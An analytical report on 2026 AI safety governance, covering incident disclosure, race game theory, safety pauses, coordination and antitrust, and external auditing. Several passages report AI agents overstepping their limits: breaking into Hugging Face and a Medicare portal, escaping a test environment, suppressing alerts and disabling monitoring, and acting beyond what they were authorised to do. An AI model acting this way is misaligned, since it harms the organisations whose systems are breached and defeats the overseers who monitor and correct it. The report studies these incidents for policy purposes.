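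OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the state was singling it out for something every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. Even if both numbers are right, the unpublished incidents may have been minor or still under investigation. Outsiders can't tell because the company decides which incidents to describe.

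### Who noticed, and when

A company can only report what it has noticed. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in gives the dates of several warning signs that people at the company saw but did not fully understand.

By 26 May, OpenAI agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team observed some of this activity around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity in its research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

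OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood in early July how significant the communication between agents was. It acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. This weakens the argument that companies should assess themselves because they know the most. OpenAI's staff had access that outside testers lack, and the company had recorded the relevant facts, but those facts did not reach the right people in a form that led them to act.

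Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke them, they learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The two companies realised only then that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, one day after finding the connection.

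OpenAI was much slower to report an earlier incident in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public data in a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing old test and training records after the Hugging Face break-in.

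Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of messages about the case that the Australian government later released. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The company wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

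| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| Who found it | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review |
| When OpenAI learned of its role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When OpenAI told the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| When the public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | Late September |

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had since learned that it was better to tell them even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the incident might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email.

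OpenAI's explanation is plausible for a delay of a few days, since a false alarm would waste a government's time, but less convincing for the four weeks between documenting the access and sending the email. The company knew enough to tell Services Australia that something had happened, and the agency could have looked for the flaw itself.

The government was not especially quick either. Services Australia saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the incident without mutual agreement. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the public heard about it from the prime minister less than two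 weeks before the hearing. Telling a government promptly may therefore not be enough to inform the public.

The Medicare case also shows how much the number of known incidents depends on how hard a company looks. OpenAI is reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025, which involves about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reported that by 2 October the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. A company that did no such search would probably report fewer incidents and look safer. Anthropic, whose agents have also broken into other organisations' systems, told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised access to the country's government systems and found none, but how reliable that result is depends on how thoroughly it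 searched.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. Before the break-in, the monitoring focused on staff using models to write code and covered research and testing less. OpenAI estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

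A later incident is a better test because it happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. According to California's complaint, an agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If this account is correct, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting problems but still could not reliably stop them.

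### Findings that hurt the company

OpenAI has also published a lot of damaging information about itself. Its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in discloses the missed warnings from May, June and July, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. In early October it reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes both findings.

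Results showing that a company's controls failed deserve more trust than reassuring ones, because the company has little reason to invent them. They also count against the idea that self-assessment is only public relations. But they do not reveal how much remains unpublished, and the wiki incident shows that OpenAI did not always volunteer them.

Publishing test results can also give others evidence to use against the company. Bonta cited the October and November findings against OpenAI in his lawsuit, with good reason, since they bear directly on whether its controls were adequate. But a rival that had the same problems and published nothing would have given him less to cite. For a similar reason, INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, restricted who could read its reports.

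In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators deeper access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Australia is considering making companies report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told an inquiry they would welcome. A reporting duty would reduce the advantage of staying silent, but only for incidents that a company has found.

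## What happens to safety commitments when competitors press ahead?

A developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes what it finds spends time and money that a less careful rival can put into its next model. Simple game-theory models show why a developer may not keep a promise to be careful under that pressure. The leading companies have loosened some promises because of competition, but in 2026 they also held back training runs and a planned release when no rival had agreed to do the same.

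### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to release competing models. Each can test fully or cut its testing short, and must choose without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what each outcome is worth, first to A and then to B, in arbitrary units.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts testing | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

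If B tests fully, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by cutting. The same holds for B, so each gains one unit by cutting, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon applied the idea to AI in a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites their report in its case against racing.

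A public promise to test fully does not change the table unless breaking it costs something. A company that looks only at these payoffs will keep the promise if the penalty it expects is greater than the one unit it gains by cutting:

*chance of detection × penalty > 1*

To deter a company from cutting its testing when it has a 25% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed 4, the most the company can earn. At a 50% chance, a penalty just over 2 would be enough, so better detection can make up for smaller fines. Under the Seoul commitments the main penalty is bad publicity, so the chance of detection matters a lot.

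### More rivals and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how an AI race changes with the number of competitors and how much they know about each other. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

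A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount improves its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its victory is now more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

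*s = µ / (e × n)*

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. Safety rises with *µ*, because a team has less reason to take risks when skill matters more than haste.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its highest (*e* = 1) and the largest possible difference in skill matters twice as much as dropping every precaution (*µ* = 2).

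| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

Information about the teams' skill makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it is otherwise unlikely to win. When everyone's skill is public, the strongest team always wins, but the smaller its lead, the fewer precautions it takes.

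Neither result holds in every case. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, extra competitors can make the race safer. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, for instance, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues' calculations suggest that secrecy may reduce the danger when each team acts alone. This is awkward for anyone who wants companies to publish more, since competitors can also learn from a system card how capable a model is. But an agreement to slow down depends on each company knowing what the others are doing. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster,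 and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Secrecy may therefore increase the danger between rivals who have made promises to each other.

### What the models leave out

AI companies release several models a year, so they play something like the two-company game repeatedly. Suppose B tests fully until A cuts its testing, and from then on always cuts too. If A cuts, it gains one unit in that round but loses one in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 3. A does no better by cutting if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. Repeated play can therefore keep both companies testing fully without a fine.

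This works only if B notices that A has cut its testing. If B needs two rounds to notice, A must value each round at least 71% as much as the one before. It also fails if A believes the next model will decide the race, because A would then have no later rounds to lose. AI that speeds up AI research makes this belief more plausible.

Other researchers have modelled the race as a series of rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a team that follows safety procedures pays extra and advances more slowly, while a team that ignores them risks a disaster that hurts only itself. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar race in which the risk of a setback grows each time the winner skips a precaution.

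A company's incentive to take precautions depends on how much of the risk it bears. In a simplified example, two careful companies finish together and split a prize of 100, so each gets 50. If one skips its precautions, it finishes first and takes the whole prize unless it has a disaster. Its expected prize is then 70 if the chance of disaster is 30%, which is better than staying careful, but only 40 if the chance is 60%, which is worse. A company that would bear all the harm from its own accident therefore has a reason to be careful even without a regulator. This reason is weaker for the worst AI accidents, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

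Companies that fall behind may also develop AI less safely than those that lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect in an idealised race, which matches what Armstrong and colleagues predicted for weak teams that know they are weak. The effect may help to explain why xAI and Mistral have done less on safety than Anthropic, although the leading companies also have more money to spend on it.

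The simple game also leaves out reputation. If customers, employees or investors give a company a reward worth more than one unit for careful testing, it does better by testing whether or not its rival does. Anthropic's "race to the top" relies on such rewards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few people do, he claims, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

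### Promises that depend on rivals

Under the "marginal risk" section of its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the other model would already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's own safeguards could prevent less of the harm. For example, if anyone can download a model that helps with a biological weapon, a refusal by ChatGPT protects fewer people.

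OpenAI attached several conditions to the clause. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that a change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the clause alongside the other revisions, and Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

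The public acknowledgement is valuable because it would give outsiders a chance to object. But the last condition requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards, since OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The least careful company at the frontier can therefore determine how careful the others have to be.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also weighs the risk from rivals' models whenever it judges safeguards, and the framework does not separately require OpenAI to announce when those models have changed the outcome. Google DeepMind and Meta have related provisions. If every company counts only the small risk that its own model adds, each can justify a release while the total risk keeps growing. OpenAI may change its provisions when it rewrites the framework.

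Anthropic made a more drastic change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed the 2023 promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Amodei argues more broadly in his essays that if careful developers stop building AI, authoritarian states may get it first and everyone loses the benefits. In the two-company game, Anthropic's old promise required it to accept a payoff of 1 when it could have had 2.

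The new condition resembles the leader's behaviour in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Unless Anthropic considers a few months a significant lead, it will rarely have to pause under the new policy.

The old promise had given competitors a reason to slow down, even if the change was more honest, as GovAI argued. A rival considering a pause could expect Anthropic to stop too if Anthropic reached the same danger, but now the rival has to assume that Anthropic may carry on.

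### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, both companies began holding back work anyway.

| When | What the company did | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Its own cyber tests |
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release | The break-in at Hugging Face |
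| August | Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Apparently, its own agents' break-ins |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Further incidents with its agents |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own safety tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | A decision to require higher standards |

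Reports differ on why OpenAI paused training in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) connected the pause to the agent that escaped its test environment on 20 September. Associated Press linked it to incidents in the summer, when agents probed US government websites. In both accounts, the pause followed an accident. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

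GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of self-assessment. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stick to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of tests that outsiders might never have seen. It may not have gone long without a new model, since Gray Swan's tracker covered a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of the year.

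Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted more time to improve its models' alignment and to protect their weights from theft. He adds that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay, which makes it the clearest case of a company slowing down on its own judgement.

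Even so, this judgement is hard to separate from the summer's accidents. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) named the Hugging Face break-in as one of two developments that had convinced him AI companies should slow down. Every pause in the table came after that break-in, including those prompted by the companies' own tests. Without it, OpenAI and Anthropic might have interpreted the same test results less cautiously.

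None of the reported causes is a legal order. California sued OpenAI only on 16 November, after most of the pauses. Worries about lawsuits and new legislation may still have influenced the companies.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where companies are only a few months apart. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that the delay from the pauses was only part of the sacrifice, because Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to alignment and safety work. However, a company can keep selling its current models while the next one is delayed, and outsiders do not know how firm the original schedule was.

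Anthropic was also in a good position to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that the company was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A reputation for caution could help with the sale. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI were both holding back some of their work, so neither gave the other a full opportunity to pull ahead.

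The pauses show that the two-company game leaves out something important, because a company that cared only about the game's payoffs would never slow down alone. Fear of an accident, concern for reputation or a comfortable lead could each explain the pauses. If the lead was the main reason, these companies may be less willing to pause when a rival catches up.

### Slowing down together

An agreement could in principle give both companies the better outcome of 3 each. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter calling on the industry to pace the frontier. Amodei took up the phrase in his essay of 12 September, which proposed that companies build AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

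Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, he was concerned that AI had begun to speed up development of the next generation of AI. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from models that weak. Current models behave badly in ways that researchers can study.

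His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators matter for the other two steps because each company would still gain by secretly breaking an agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

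Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", which does not bind xAI to anything. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither had fully endorsed the plan. President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown two days later and dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

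Chinese competition is a problem for any agreement among American companies to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, but he estimated in November that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans slowed down that much and Chinese developers did not, the lead could disappear. This is presumably why Amodei combines the plan with limits on exports to China.

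American antitrust law is another obstacle. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks similar. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for a waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for the safety talks it had been holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Those talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Companies face less legal risk when they warn each other about a dangerous flaw than when they agree on when to release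 their next models.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an effort to attach such an exemption to the annual defence bill. As Bloomberg described the proposal, it covers only information sharing. Companies could tell each other that a model was dangerous, but the exemption would not clearly allow them to agree to stop training it.

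### Would coordinated slowing be a cartel?

The two-company game also describes ordinary price competition, with "keeps prices high" in place of "tests fully" and "cuts prices" in place of "cuts testing". The companies would again like to agree on a payoff of 3 each, but competition law tries to prevent this because customers benefit when both cut their prices. The payoffs alone therefore cannot show whether an agreement protects the public or exploits it.

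The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* accepts that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions but argues that his plan would create a cartel from which Anthropic would profit. A limit on progress could preserve the current ranking, with Anthropic near the top, and spare the leaders some of the cost of competing. The magazine also argues that the accompanying rules would shut out newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse", though they too propose a way to organise safety talks. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies are also concerned about large companies gaining power.

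Amodei gave his critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He thinks this makes the plan realistic, because companies will not agree to something that ruins them. A competition lawyer could read the same words as describing what members gain from a cartel.

One reply is that a limit on the most advanced models could help smaller companies by holding back the leaders while others caught up. This would depend on the limit's design. A cap on model capability would restrain only the companies that had reached it, while an equal cap on everyone's rate of improvement would keep the followers behind.

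Supporters can also answer that antitrust law already distinguishes between kinds of cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement to slow the introduction of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. One option it offered them was that existing principles can identify genuine and narrowly tailored cooperation. A short delay until a specific safeguard works would pass such a test more easily than a permanent speed limit, and companies could agree on either without discussing prices or customers.

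It is hard to show that the danger justifies a restriction, because most of the evidence comes from the companies that would benefit from one. Karpf accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. A government could hear from smaller companies and customers before setting a limit, and could bind companies that refused to cooperate.

Amodei has also called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, and in November he proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. This weakens the charge that he wants a private cartel, since lawmakers would set the limits. They would still need someone with enough access to a company's training runs to tell whether it was complying.

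## Would outside auditors or an industry-funded standards body do better?

On 29 September 2026, six American companies promised to have outsiders check their safety controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". The text runs to 308 words, according to Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026). It commits each company to four layers of control:

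- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they do not break into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
- have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

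NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* noted that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The third layer may matter most at xAI, which in 2025 dropped its commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge of supervising the companies. The accord also leaves open who counts as independent, what the auditor must test and whether the public will see the results. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

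CNA (2026) reported that the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on some deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

These deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, provided the companies announce whom they have hired. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. Until the standards arrive in February, auditors can only check a company against its own policies, and the companies will probably have written the new standards too.

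### What different outsiders can find out

The accord treats "auditor" and "evaluator" as alternatives, although they usually do different jobs. An *external evaluator* tests a model, often in the last weeks before its release. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. An evaluator can show that a model did something dangerous in a test, but may learn little about how the company's staff would respond to an alert.

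An *external auditor* checks a company's controls and claims against a standard. In finance, that standard is a set of accounting rules the company did not write. A frontier developer usually writes its own standard, so an auditor might find that the developer followed every rule in a weak framework. An auditor also has almost nothing to check when xAI writes that it "may" shut down a dangerous system.

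Some of METR's work is closer to auditing than to testing. In October and November 2026, it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on automated AI research. In these reviews, METR examined Anthropic's argument that the risk was acceptable.

An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company with ongoing access similar to an employee's, as Amodei proposed in September. This person could notice problems that nobody had thought to show an outsider. An evaluator already at OpenAI might have connected the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, or might have missed them, as the company's own staff did.

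METR has tried shorter stays. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and reported in March finding several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research also found new flaws. Both companies had strong reasons to find these flaws themselves, so this is good evidence that outsiders can catch what companies miss. But the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in were spread over almost seven weeks, and a three-week visit could have missed most of them.

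| | External evaluator | External auditor | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical access | A model, for a limited time, plus whatever information the company supplies | Records, staff and controls within an agreed scope | Lasting access to systems and staff |
| Can conclude | That a model showed a certain ability or behaviour in tests | That the company did or did not follow its stated rules | That daily practice does or does not match what the company reports |
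| Main weakness | Sees little of how the company uses the results | Depends on how strict the rules are | May become too close to colleagues, or be unable to publish |

Outsiders have already given one important warning. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and studied private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. Less than two months after the May report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

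Better access can improve an outsider's findings, but it doesn't give anyone the power to act on them. The companies that participated in METR's report could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. They were also free to ignore the report.

### When the company pays its auditor

Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can replace one who is too strict. Suppose an auditor expects to earn 50 in future profit from a client, and a critical report would create a 40% chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs the auditor 20 on average. An auditor who cared only about money would report the problem if

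*chance of exposure × penalty for a false report > chance of losing the client × future profit*

If there is a 10% chance that someone exposes a false report, the penalty must be more than 200 to deter false reporting. A reformer can therefore make false reports easier to detect, increase the penalty or stop the client from choosing the auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested such reforms in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. In a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system. The others continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

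Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

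Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. A *standard deviation* measures how widely factories differ in how much they pollute, so this was a modest but real improvement. The experiment is unusually strong evidence because it assigned factories to the new system at random.

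It is less clear how much of this would carry over to AI. An inspector can remeasure a chimney's smoke and compare it with a legal limit, but nobody can do that with a finding of "low" misalignment risk. The method would work better for narrower claims, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests or how quickly staff respond to an alert. A second team could repeat some of those tests without telling the auditor in advance which ones.

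Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Developers would also worry about sharing secrets with an evaluator they had not chosen. Gujarat's regulator could punish polluters, which gave factories a reason to clean up once auditors began reporting honestly. The experiment does not show how much the factories would have improved without that threat, or exactly how much each reform contributed. It shows that letting clients choose and pay their auditors can corrupt a whole profession, but not that AI auditors are dishonest.

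METR, which assesses AI companies' risks, says it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Featured Research* adds that the organisation takes no payment for its risk assessments.

AI companies do give METR access to their models and large amounts of free use, which it needs for its research. A company that disliked its findings could withdraw both. Some donors also have indirect ties to the industry. For example, METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Neither fact shows that METR has softened a finding, but taking no funding from AI companies does not mean it has no connection with them.

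Independence is also expensive. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, says it must compete with the companies for staff who understand the latest safety research. METR can afford to do so for now because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Other evaluators may not find such generous donors, and donations would be an unreliable way to fund a permanent inspection system.

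Large consulting firms have the staff for regular audits but may do other business with the companies they audit. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude and to help large businesses adopt it. That gives Accenture a commercial interest in Claude's success. Before relying on an Accenture audit of Anthropic's safety, readers would need to know how much the firm earned from the partnership and whether separate staff did the audit.

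A fund shared by several companies, like the one in Gujarat, would stop each company from choosing its own auditor. The accord does not create such a fund, but an industry body could.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has a safety association, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on subjects such as evaluations and safety frameworks and helps fund safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities.

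This can save time and spread good methods. If one company finds a way around its own safeguards, the others can check whether their models have the same weakness. But the forum does not inspect its members, approve their model releases or fine them for breaking promises. It has even less power over its members than the chemical industry's association had under Responsible Care, which made its codes a condition of membership.

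TechCentral noted in July 2026 that xAI was the only major frontier lab outside the forum. A voluntary association has the least influence over companies that choose not to join, and these may include the least careful ones.

### Why developers wanted a regulator in July

The companies became more interested in a stronger body after the US government intervened twice in their releases. In May 2026 Trump had dropped a planned order for voluntary government reviews after last-minute objections from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others. The Decoder reported that the draft would have allowed a 90-day review, which some companies wanted to cut to 14 days. In June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary arrangement, but officials still had to work out the details.

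The same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, days after their launch. According to TechCentral, researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they had simply asked the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them.

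Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide overnight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that it then negotiated with the government for two and a half weeks. OpenAI, hoping to avoid similar treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. It released the model publicly in July after tests with the Commerce Department.

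Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that both companies considered the government's demands excessive. Neither could find out in advance what tests a model had to pass. The interventions show that the government could stop a release without a new AI law. They also gave developers a commercial reason to want a regulator, because a known test is easier to plan for than a sudden order.

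### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. The body would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Most of the new body's money would probably come from the AI industry, since it would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power.

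The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority of independent members, although his essay did not specify this. The body would classify models as "frontier" by their benchmark scores and exempt all others.

At first, companies would voluntarily submit a frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyber and biological dangers, as well as signs that a model tries to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. This requirement could also apply to foreign and open-weight models.

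Hassabis also anticipated that companies might train their models to pass the body's tests. The body would at first write the tests with the developers, but would later write its own and keep them secret. It could also encourage outside auditors to help with the assessments and could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

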